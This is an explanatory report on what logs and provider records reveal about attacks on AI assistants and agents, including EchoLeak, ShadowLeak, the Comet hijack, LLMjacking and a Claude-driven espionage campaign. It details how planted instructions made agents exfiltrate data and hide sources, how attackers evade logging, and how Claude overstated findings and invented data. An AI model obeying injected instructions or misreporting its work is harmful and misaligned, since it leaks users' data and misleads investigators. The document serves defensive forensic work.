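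Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study based on public information. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

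There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real customer. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in the sense that Aim Labs made it work on Microsoft's live product. In Aim Labs' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Ravia does not explain how Microsoft established this, and most customers would have had trouble checking it from their own logs.

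### From the e-mail to the attacker's server

The attack started with an e-mail from outside the company. The e-mail was plain text addressed to the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed it. Aim Labs also made the e-mail long, with sections on many office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions. An investigator who knew about the attack would probably notice such a message. It would still be in the mailbox unless a person or retention rule had deleted it.

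Later, perhaps weeks later, the employee asked Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents, followed the e-mail's instructions, and put private data into the address of an image in its reply. One instruction was not to refer to the e-mail, so the reply did not cite it. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The browser then tried to load the image. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a set of rules that limits where the browser may load content from. The policy would have blocked an image from the attacker's site, but it allowed images from Microsoft Teams. One Teams address would fetch content from any web address included in the request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data still in the address.

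The attacker only had to read the server's ordinary web log. Reddy and Gujral write that the request in that log would come either from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's network address. With the Teams relay, the request would presumably come from Microsoft's servers, since Teams made it. If police seized the attacker's server, the log might therefore identify the victim only through the stolen text.

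### What the browser keeps

Browser history records the address and title of each page a user visits, and the time of the visit. It does not normally include the images and scripts that those pages load. For EchoLeak, the history would contain a visit to the Copilot page but not the image request that leaked the data. If the employee was using Copilot inside the Outlook or Teams desktop application, the browser history would not contain the Copilot visit either.

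A click makes a large difference to what the browser records. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. Like EchoLeak, it began with an e-mail and put private data into a web address, but the user had to click a link to send the data, which was invisible on screen. Clicking a link opens a page, so the browser would normally have saved the full address, including the data, in its history.

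The browser's cache, which holds copies of downloaded files, is a better place to look for an image. Browsers store each cached file with its full address, so for EchoLeak the cache could have contained the attacker's domain and the stolen text. But a setting in the server's reply can stop the browser from keeping a copy, and newer files gradually replace older ones, so finding nothing in the cache a month later is only weak evidence that the browser never requested the image.

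A browser's developer tools, the panel programmers use to inspect web pages, can list every request with its full address, its time and the part of the page that caused it. In most browsers the list starts only when someone opens the panel, and it usually disappears when they close it. Hardly anyone would have the panel open while asking Copilot a routine question, so it is mainly useful to researchers who repeat an attack on a test account. They can no longer do this for EchoLeak because Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

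A website can also ask browsers to send it a report whenever they block something under its content security policy. Each report includes the page, the rule and the blocked address, although some browsers shorten the address to its domain. These reports would not have revealed EchoLeak, because browsers report only requests that break the policy, and the policy allowed the request to Teams. Customers would not have received the reports either, because they go to whoever runs the website, which for Copilot is Microsoft.

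The reports would be more useful to the kitchen-appliance shop, which runs its own chat page. If the shop allows images only from its own domain, a report of a blocked image from an unknown domain could mean that someone had got the assistant to put the image in a reply. The attempt would have failed, but the shop could look for the planted text before the attacker found a way around the policy. Browser extensions also cause many of these reports by adding content to pages, so the shop would have to filter those out.

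### What DNS and proxy logs keep

Before a browser contacts a website, it looks up the site's network address in the Domain Name System (DNS). A company's DNS log can include the domain name, the time and the device that made the request. It does not include the rest of the web address, where the EchoLeak attack put the stolen data. The log may also miss repeat visits, because devices store recent answers, and it misses encrypted lookups that browsers send to an outside DNS service.

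A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic usually logs the user or device, the domain, the time and the amount of data. One that does can also log the full web address. Companies often exempt Microsoft 365 from decryption because decrypting the traffic can slow down or break the applications. In an EchoLeak attack, that exemption would have kept the stolen data out of the only network log that could contain it.

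The following table compares EchoLeak with two simpler ways of sending data in a web address. The middle column applies if the website has no policy to block the image.

| Record | User clicks a link to the attacker's site | Page loads an image from the attacker's site | Page loads an image through Teams (EchoLeak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser history | Full address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer tools, if open | Full address | Full address | Full Teams address, with the attacker's address inside it |
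| DNS log | Attacker's domain | Attacker's domain | Teams domain |
| Proxy log without decryption | Attacker's domain | Attacker's domain | Teams domain |
| Proxy log with decryption | Full address | Full address | Full Teams address, with the attacker's address inside it |

A common way to find data theft is to look for domains that nobody in the company has contacted before. This could work for the two simpler methods, but not for EchoLeak, because a company that uses Teams contacts Teams' domains all day. The lookup of the attacker's domain would have happened on Microsoft's network, where the customer has no log.

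If the proxy decrypts Teams traffic, an analyst can search for requests that contain a second web address. Reddy and Gujral describe the Teams service as a preview tool, which normally fetches content from other sites, so a second address alone is not suspicious. The analyst would have to look for an unfamiliar domain followed by an unusually long piece of text, and could easily miss a short secret, such as a six-digit security code.

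Reddy and Gujral also compared possible defences against each step of the attack. They expect a stricter content security policy to stop the automatic leak, and monitoring of outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses to fail. They ran no experiments, but their comparison fits what the logs would have contained.

### SearchLeak: a similar relay through Bing

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a later Copilot flaw that used another trusted Microsoft service, Bing. A link to Microsoft's own website could carry instructions for Copilot's search page. When the user clicked the link, Copilot searched the user's mailbox and began a reply that contained an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after the reply was complete. By then the browser had requested the image from Bing, and Bing's servers had contacted the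 attacker's server.

Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. It assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also points out that tools for blocking dangerous links were unlikely to flag a link to microsoft.com.

At the proxy, the image request would have looked like someone using Bing. But SearchLeak should have left better evidence than EchoLeak at the start of the attack, because the user clicked a link whose address contained the attacker's instructions. The browser history and the logs of a proxy that decrypts traffic would normally contain that address, as would the message that delivered the link. Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search addresses that include web-page code or instructions to put data into an image address.

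However, the stored reply could mislead an analyst if Microsoft saved the version that the safeguard had changed. The image would appear as harmless text, and the analyst might conclude that the safeguard had worked. The analyst would need the request to Bing to learn that the data had left.

In both flaws, the user's browser at least made a request, which it would not do if the provider's own servers sent the data.

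### Microsoft's audit record for Copilot

A Microsoft customer investigating EchoLeak would do better to begin with Copilot's own records. If an organisation has auditing turned on, Microsoft creates an audit record each time someone uses Copilot. The record includes the user, the time and the application, such as Word or Teams. Its AccessedResources field lists the files, e-mails and other items that Copilot used for its answer. For each item, the field can include the name, location and sensitivity label, as well as what Copilot did with the item.

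This list could connect the attacker's e-mail to the leak. Suppose an employee asked about the leave policy, and the record lists an e-mail from an unknown sender and a confidential file about a merger, neither of which has much to do with the question. The record identifies the e-mail, so an investigator can look it up in the mailbox and check who sent it.

A missing item is weaker evidence, because a flaw that Microsoft fixed on 17 August 2025 had left some file access out of these records, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports a test after the fix in which the record did list the files Copilot had used. Earlier records, including all those from the period when EchoLeak worked, may still be incomplete.

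The audit record also has two flags for attacks. JailbreakDetected marks direct attacks, which come in the user's prompt. XPIADetected (XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attack") applies to each item in AccessedResources and is true if Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in that item. A true value therefore identifies the document or e-mail that contained the injected instructions.

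An item may be malicious even when its XPIADetected flag is false. Aim Labs wrote its e-mail to get past Microsoft's filter for these attacks, so a flag based on the same filter would have been false. An older version of Microsoft's documentation does not list the flag, so records from early 2025 may not have had it. An alert on the flag is worth having, but it finds only attacks Microsoft has already recognised.

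### Where Microsoft keeps the text

The audit record contains identifiers for the prompt and the reply, but not their text. Microsoft stores the text in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, as davidrobbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*. Investigators can search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal and internal investigations. Copilot customers are therefore better off than developers who rely on Azure OpenAI's default logs.

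Microsoft says the stored replies include text, links and references. In an EchoLeak attack, the stored reply might therefore have included the image's address, which contained the attacker's domain and the stolen data. If Microsoft saved the reply with that address intact, it would be the best evidence available to the customer.

Searching the folder for the attacker's domain would find the reply but not the employee's question, because eDiscovery returns only the messages that contain the keyword. davidrobbins describes a premium option that adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match. Another option collects the files that a reply links to. The reply did not cite the EchoLeak e-mail, so this option probably would not have collected it, and an investigator would need the identifier from the audit record.

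Scripts can miss text too. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a script that retrieved Copilot conversations from a mailbox but returned blank previews for some replies. The full text of those replies was stored in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and was easy to decode once someone had noticed. A script that searched only the previews would have missed any matches in those replies.

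Analysts can search the audit records in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, or in the CloudAppEvents table in Defender, its security product. They could look for interactions in which Copilot used both an e-mail from outside the company and a file with a confidential label, though they would need the mail log to identify the senders. The search would make a poor permanent alert, because a salesperson who asks Copilot to compare a customer's e-mail with an internal price list would set it off. It is more practical as a one-time search after a flaw like EchoLeak becomes public.

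Microsoft's standard audit service normally keeps records for 180 days, so a company that began such a search on 11 June 2025 could go back to about mid-December 2024. If it waited until September, it would have lost every record from before March, including those from the first weeks after Aim Labs found the flaw.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, has also had logging gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the tool did not log certain administrative actions, such as changes to how an assistant was shared or whether it required a login. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but as of March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again not being logged consistently. Customers should therefore test the log more than once, for example by making a harmless change to a test assistant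 and checking that it was recorded.

### When an agent does the browsing

With Copilot, a person used the browser and the assistant only supplied the reply, whereas an AI browser has an agent that opens pages, clicks and fills in forms for the user. In 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack on one such browser, Perplexity's Comet, that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to handle the invitation, hidden instructions led the agent to the attacker's website. The agent then looked through folders on the user's computer, opened files and sent their contents to the attacker.

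Zenity Labs reported the problem in October 2025, and Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local files. Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the fix worked.

The agent sent the data by opening a web address that contained the contents of the files. The browser handled this as a normal page request, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. Browser history should therefore be much more useful here than it was for EchoLeak. If Comet saves the agent's visits as it does the user's, the history would contain the attacker's address with the stolen text, and perhaps entries for the local files the agent had just opened. The DNS log would contain the attacker's domain, because no trusted service relayed the request.

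However, as with a hijacked coding agent, an employer who saw only the browser history might suspect the employee of stealing the files. The calendar invitation would support the employee's account, but an investigator would also need evidence that the agent, rather than the employee, had opened the pages.

Technical details about the browser may not settle this. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared the details that AI browsing agents reveal to websites. On a Mac, four agents, including Comet, reported the computer's own system, screen size and number of processor cores. Comet's font settings differed from the others', but a proxy log would not include those.

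Timing is more promising. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared 72 visits by people, 216 by agents that used language models, and 432 by simple scripted bots. The median time between the first and last request was similar for people (39 seconds) and agents (44 seconds). But the median gap between requests was 0.6 seconds for people and 3.2 for agents, probably because an agent has to wait for the model before each action. People also moved the pointer and scrolled more. Four detection models each correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test data, although these came from only four people.

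In that experiment, the websites collected the data. In an attack like the Comet one, the attacker owns the website, so the victim's company would have to rely on its own proxy log. That log could contain the times of requests, but not pointer movements or scrolling. A single page load that carries stolen data has no gaps between requests to measure, so the analyst would have to look at the pages loaded before it.

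A record of the agent's actions from the browser's maker would be much better evidence, but customers cannot assume that one exists. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the company's AI browser, Atlas, did not send business customers' activity to the Compliance API, its interface for exporting records, or to the customers' security monitoring and eDiscovery tools. In July 2026, Stan reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas would close on 9 August and that its browsing agent would move into a new ChatGPT desktop application. Companies that adopt the new application should check whether it exports the pages the agent opened and the instructions it was following.

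## Attacks where the provider holds the main evidence

A database, process or browser log is useful only if the attack passes through the system that keeps it. In September 2025, an intruder with a stolen server role called a model on Bedrock without touching the customer's application. Earlier that year, security researchers got ChatGPT's research agent to send private data out from OpenAI's servers. A group of spies used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, each of which could see only the attack on itself. In all three cases, the company that ran the model had the best evidence of what the model had done.

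### A stolen server role on AWS

AWS's incident responders reconstructed the Bedrock intrusion from CloudTrail entries. The customer ran a web application on a rented server with a role called webdev. A flaw in the application let outsiders make the server send web requests to addresses they chose. The intruder used it to reach the metadata service, an internal address where programs on the server collect the role's temporary credentials. The newer version of this service requires a session token, but this server still accepted requests to the older version, which doesn't.

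With the credentials, the intruder could act as webdev from another computer. AWS published four of the resulting entries.

| Time (UTC) | Region | CloudTrail event | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:53:49 | us-east-1 | CreateUser, denied | Tried to create a user called "adm1n" |
| 15:59:29 | us-east-1 | ConsoleLogin, successful | Signed in to AWS's web console without a second factor |
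| 17:20:00 | us-east-2 | ListFoundationModels | Looked up the available models |
| 17:25:48 | us-east-2 | Converse | Called Amazon's Nova Pro model, with 944 input and 126 output tokens |

The sequence took 92 minutes. Other fields connect the steps. The session name is the server's identifier, so the customer could tell which machine the credentials came from. The first entry also shows that the older metadata service had issued them, and the third shows that the request came from a console session.

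CloudTrail has no entry for the theft of the credentials, but the web server's log might have one. If the intruder put the metadata service's address in the request line, a log in nginx's default format would include it. None of the four later steps needed the customer's server or database, so those systems' logs would not have revealed the misuse of the model.

The entry for the failed first step includes the user name that the intruder wanted, but the entry for the model call does not show what the prompt or reply said. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the prompt was about 700 words long and the reply about 95, which is longer than a test message needs to be. The prompt could have been a set of instructions, a pasted document or a list of customers. If it contained personal data, the company might have had to notify people. Only an invocation log for us-east-2 could show what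 the prompt contained, and only if someone had turned the log on before the call. AWS does not state whether this customer had done so.

The call probably cost less than a cent, so a billing alert would have missed it. The caller's identity was a much better clue. The customer confirmed that the web application had no business reason to use Bedrock, so any Bedrock call by webdev was suspicious. If the intruder had stolen the support assistant's role instead, the call would have been harder to notice, because that role calls Bedrock all day.

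The log records the change of Region but not the reason for it. AWS considers the change almost certainly deliberate, since companies often monitor some Regions less closely than others. That is plausible, but by then the intruder was working in the web console, where the Region is a menu choice, and may just have been looking for a usable model.

Some intruders also choose names that mislead whoever reads the log. AWS has seen ordinary users named "root", and a role that imitated AWS's support role by using a capital I in place of a lower-case l. Other intruders have created a user called HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS, the text CloudTrail inserts when a login fails because of a wrong user name. An analyst could easily mistake such a user for a redacted entry.

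### LLMjacking: theft of model access for resale

An intruder who finds a working model can also sell access to it. Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking (Brucato, 2024). In the case Brucato describes, attackers took cloud credentials from a vulnerable web server and tried them on Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay that lets many people use a pool of stolen keys without seeing the keys.

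Brucato estimated that LLMjacking could cost a victim $46,080 a day in the worst case. This assumed that an attacker used Claude 2 all day at its limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four Regions, at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

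By 2026, some victims were receiving bills of that size. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant and Google's threat analysts saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations had run up $1 million before access was cut off. The analysts published their findings in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a resale service that left its victim with almost $1 million in model costs while offering customers unlimited access for about $60 a month.

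This kind of theft involves so many calls that it is much easier to see in a provider's records than the single Converse call of September 2025. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 Bedrock requests by attackers over several months of 2024, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July. One of Mandiant's cases involved more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. In several incidents, the victim had never activated the model services, so there was no application trace to consult and no normal use that could have masked the calls.

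An attacker can make the count less obvious by spreading the calls over many identities. Sugue describes one who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the provider's billing interface to measure the cost to the victim. Sysdig found another intruder who had moved through 19 AWS identities. An alert on calls per identity could miss either attacker, so counting calls for the whole account also helps.

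The log entry also depends on which operation the attacker calls. A Converse call does not produce an InvokeModel entry, and Sysdig saw attackers start using Converse within 30 days of its introduction. McCloskey (2026) found in *Beyond valid credentials* that some newer tools for testing stolen keys use Converse and others use InvokeModel. A rule that looks for only one of these names will miss some of the tests.

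Analysts who hide read-only events in CloudTrail to reduce noise could also hide the model calls. The readOnly field is true in the sample InvokeModel entry that Brucato published and in Sysdig's sample Converse entry. AWS, however, gives the Converse call as an example of a "false" value, and suggests using the field to separate reconnaissance from actions that have an effect.

### What the stolen access was used for

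Sysdig could read many of the attackers' prompts because it had turned on invocation logging. About 95% of the content was role-play, much of it sexual. One prompt concerned a student's final project and included names that placed the user at a Russian university. Sysdig believes the student reached the model through a bot hosted outside Russia. If so, the source address in CloudTrail would have pointed to the wrong country, and only the text of the prompt hinted at who the user was.

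These prompts are not a representative sample of all stolen access. Some attackers first check whether invocation logging is on, and the proxy software that Brucato identified is designed to refuse AWS keys from accounts that have it. Others delete the logging configuration. Sysdig's figures therefore come mostly from people who didn't check, and more careful users may have used their access for other things. The attackers' caution also suggests that turning on invocation logging could deter some of them.

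### Failed calls that looked successful in CloudTrail

A thief can test a stolen key by sending Bedrock an invalid request, such as one with a negative limit on reply length. Bedrock returns a validation error if the key can reach the model and "access denied" if it can't. Before July 2024, CloudTrail recorded the validation error, and Brucato published a detection rule that searched InvokeModel entries for it.

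The rule would have stopped working after 8 July because of the logging fault Sysdig found. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) explains that the caller still received the error, but CloudTrail left it out of the entry.

Because of this, an analyst searching for failed tests would find nothing, and a count of successful calls would be too high. The busiest days Sysdig recorded, 11 and 24 July, both came after the change. A victim with only CloudTrail could not have worked out how many of the 61,000 calls on 11 July had produced an answer, since Sysdig's sample entries from that year don't include token counts either.

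Sysdig noticed the fault on 16 July and reported it the next day. AWS confirmed the problem on 22 July and announced a fix on 9 August, which Sysdig verified on 22 August. In log entries from the affected weeks, a missing error code is not evidence that a call succeeded.

Sysdig also noticed that some invalid Converse calls left no CloudTrail entry. Bedrock's engineers replied in November that this was intended but not yet documented. AWS's client software checks certain settings before it sends the request, so a call that fails the check never reaches Bedrock. A thief can't use these failed calls to test a key without being logged, because the check gives the same error whether or not the key has access.

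### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

Customers can at least search CloudTrail themselves. Users of ChatGPT's Deep Research agent had no equivalent log of the agent's web requests. Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail so that it could read e-mail as well as web pages.

In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes how its researchers used a single e-mail to make the agent leak personal data. The e-mail's instructions could be hidden from a human reader, for example as white text on a white background. When the user later asked for research on that day's messages, the agent found an employee's name and address in another e-mail and opened a URL containing them. The user did not have to open the malicious e-mail or click anything. After several failures,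 Radware found a version that worked every time in repeated tests, but it does not say how many it ran.

In EchoLeak, the victim's browser had to request an image, but in ShadowLeak the agent's browsing tool made the request from OpenAI's cloud, so it never crossed the victim's network. The victim's DNS and proxy logs would show an ordinary connection to ChatGPT but not the attacker's domain. Decrypting the traffic might reveal the user's question and the finished report, but not the request that carried the data. Radware also found no restriction on which sites the agent could contact, so the attacker didn't need a trusted relay such as Teams.

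Radware reports that its chief technology officer, David Aviv, said there was "no way for victims to know their data has been compromised", which is nearly right. The malicious e-mail would still be in the mailbox unless someone had deleted it, and an investigator could find it by searching for hidden text. The chat history might also show that the user had asked about that day's messages. Together these would make a leak plausible, but they would not prove that the agent had followed the e-mail's instructions.

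Proof would have to come from OpenAI or the attacker. OpenAI ran the browsing tool and could have logged every URL it opened, although Radware does not describe what OpenAI kept. The attacker's web server would have received the data in a request from an OpenAI IP address. The agent had encoded the employee's name and address in Base64, so anyone searching that server's log for the name would have to decode the data first.

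Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware demonstrated the attack but did not report any real victims. A company that wanted to check whether it had been attacked would need OpenAI's records from the day it connected Gmail until the fix. Radware does not give the exact date of the fix.

Radware tested only Gmail but expects the same method to work through other connected services, such as calendars, shared files and GitHub. It recommends removing hidden text from e-mails before an agent reads them, and continuously comparing the agent's actions with what the user asked for. Radware sells a product for protecting agents, so it has an interest in this advice. A customer could make that comparison for an agent that runs entirely on OpenAI's servers only if OpenAI provided a record of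 the agent's actions.

### An espionage campaign across about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

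The attackers had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They presented the work as defensive testing by a security firm. Each task could look legitimate on its own, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate.

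Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. According to Anthropic's summary, people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

The percentage seems to cover only running the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic estimated the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation.

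Outsiders can do little to check such figures. Anthropic's summary originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, and a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Only Anthropic had the usage logs needed to tell which was right.

### What Anthropic and the targets could each see

Anthropic had the instructions, the accounts that sent them and much of what came back from the targets' systems. Claude analysed large amounts of stolen data, so the data had to pass through the model. Claude also kept notes on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. Klein said the usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

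A target's logs would have covered only its own part of this. They might have contained network scans, logins with stolen passwords, database queries and perhaps a new administrator account. The attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, so these traces could have come from an ordinary intrusion. The attackers' machines sent the prompts to Anthropic, so the target's network would normally have had no record of them. Very fast requests might suggest automation, but scripts can produce those too.

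Anthropic's records were not enough on their own either, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and described public information as an important discovery. A conversation log could therefore describe in detail a theft that never happened. To confirm an intrusion, an investigator would also want the target's login and database records.

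Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It found evidence that the group had handed access to some systems to other teams after the first stage. If those teams worked without Claude, only the target's logs would show their activity. The same would be true of a campaign that used a model running on the attackers' own computers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state-sponsored group to build its own system, and suspected that this group wanted to be noticed.

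### Criticism of the missing technical indicators

Security companies that investigate an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's tools and the addresses of the computers involved. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can search for these indicators to check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic's public report included no such indicators.

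Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and details of the failures. According to CyberScoop, Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public.

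The criticism about indicators seems fair. Anthropic could warn the targets it had identified, but an organisation that it had missed and that had no sharing agreement could not search its own logs for the attackers' addresses. Existing detections for common tools would help only partly, because legitimate security testers use the same tools. The attackers could have learned from published indicators which of their machines Anthropic knew about, but they would already have noticed that their accounts had been banned.

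Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes more such operations. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The report says Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A target that hears nothing from Anthropic or its partners still has to discover the intrusion from its own records.

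## Can invocation logs alone identify an attack? Two experiments

An invocation log may contain the full text of an attack, but the shop's support assistant makes about 600,000 model calls a month, far more than an analyst can read. Another language model could search the log for attacks instead. Maxim Chernyshev of Deakin University and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 on a chatbot that wrote SQL, and in 2025 on agents.

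### The 2024 experiment: finding prompt-to-SQL attacks

In *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis*, Chernyshev, Baig and Doss (2024) proposed that developers keep invocation logs as forensic evidence before any incident occurs. They tested how well 13 models could find prompt-to-SQL attacks in such logs.

For *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and LangChain to build a web application much like the chatbot that Pedro and colleagues had attacked a year earlier. They wrote the malicious prompts by hand, some to delete tables and others to get around access restrictions. These were direct injections, so the results don't show whether a model could find instructions planted in a document.

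For each request, the application logged the time, a unique request identifier, the user's prompt and the model's output. If a user asks the chatbot to delete a table and the output is a query that deletes it, the entry is strong evidence of an attempted attack. The entry doesn't include the database's response, so it doesn't show whether the table was deleted.

None of them identifies the user either. If someone claims to be another customer, as in one of the 2023 attacks, even a very capable model could only guess from the log whether the claim was true.

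The researchers gave each of the 13 models log entries and instructed it to look for security incidents. Each model returned a verdict of "NORMAL" or "INCIDENT", the positions of any suspicious entries, and an explanation. The researchers repeated this with different settings. They used the original entries rather than summaries, which reduced the number of model calls and probably improved accuracy, since a summary can easily lose the wording that reveals an injection.

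The team concluded that "selected" models were potentially useful for this task, which suggests that others were not. The individual scores are out of date, since the models included Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, which newer versions have replaced. But the fields missing from the log would limit a current model in the same way.

### Temperature and context size

Temperature was one of two settings that influenced the 2024 results. It controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At a high temperature, a model could label the same log "INCIDENT" on one run and "NORMAL" on the next. This is a problem in an investigation, because a second examiner should be able to repeat the analysis and get the same result.

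Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more consistent, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same input. Some models don't let users change the temperature. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) could run GPT-5 only at its default temperature of 1 in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. An investigator should therefore save the model's answer along with the exact model version, settings and log entries.

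A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In the 2024 experiment, context windows ranged from about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B to 1 million for the Gemini 1.5 models. Models whose windows were too small for the whole log received it in chunks.

Splitting a log into chunks can hide an attack that develops over several requests. Suppose that in entry 40 a user asks for the names of all the tables, and in entry 90 asks for the contents of one of them. A model given both entries may detect the pattern, but if they are in different chunks, each may look like curiosity. Grouping entries by conversation before splitting the log would help, if the application logged a conversation identifier.

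### The 2025 study: compromised agents

The later study, Chernyshev's *When AI Investigates AI*, tested 12 models on 1,046 simulated attack scenarios. The models had to classify whether an attack had compromised an agent's task and reconstruct a structured timeline of events.

In the most prominent result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, captured critical forensic entities with 86% accuracy. Yin and colleagues explain that an entity in digital forensics is the smallest piece of information that is useful as evidence, such as a file name, a network address or a time. The 86% therefore measures how well the model extracted the details of an incident, not the share of attacks it found or the share of its alerts that were correct.

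At 86% accuracy, a timeline that needed 50 such details would have about seven missing or wrong. This may be acceptable for a first draft that an investigator checks against the log, but less so if one of the seven is the account that received stolen money.

GPT-4o was notably consistent at generating executable code to reconstruct the timeline. This has an advantage over a written account because an investigator can inspect the code and rerun it on the same records.

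The study also measured a trade-off between precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that cause an alert. The researchers had the models output a confidence level with each verdict so that an investigator could ignore verdicts below a chosen threshold. Higher thresholds improved precision but substantially reduced recall.

As a hypothetical example, consider a log that contains ten attacks. At a low threshold, a model might flag nine of them along with nine harmless entries, for 90% recall and 50% precision. At a high threshold, it might flag five attacks and one harmless entry, for 50% recall and 83% precision. An investigator who knows about a breach and wants to find every affected customer would choose the low threshold, but it would be a poor choice for an alert that wakes someone at night.

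### Studies with newer models

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make only claims that the evidence supports when they read saved logs from an agent in a simulated bank. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are much newer than those in Chernyshev's studies, though neither is the strongest available.

In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The agent's record of the payment listed its source as "in-3", and the researchers asked which earlier record that referred to. Only a separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. Without the table, the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient, even though the bill was the obvious candidate because it contained the account number.

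The researchers ran 64 cases, of which 28 needed the table. The following results are for those 28.

| Model | Table supplied? | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

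Sonnet's problem was that it assumed the citation referred to a plausible record. It had not read carelessly, since in all 64 cases it found every earlier record that contained the value in question. Its assumptions were usually true, which makes them harder to catch, because an investigator who checks a few against the full record may conclude that the model is reliable. In a dispute over who caused a payment, the other side could fairly ask for evidence to support such an assumption.

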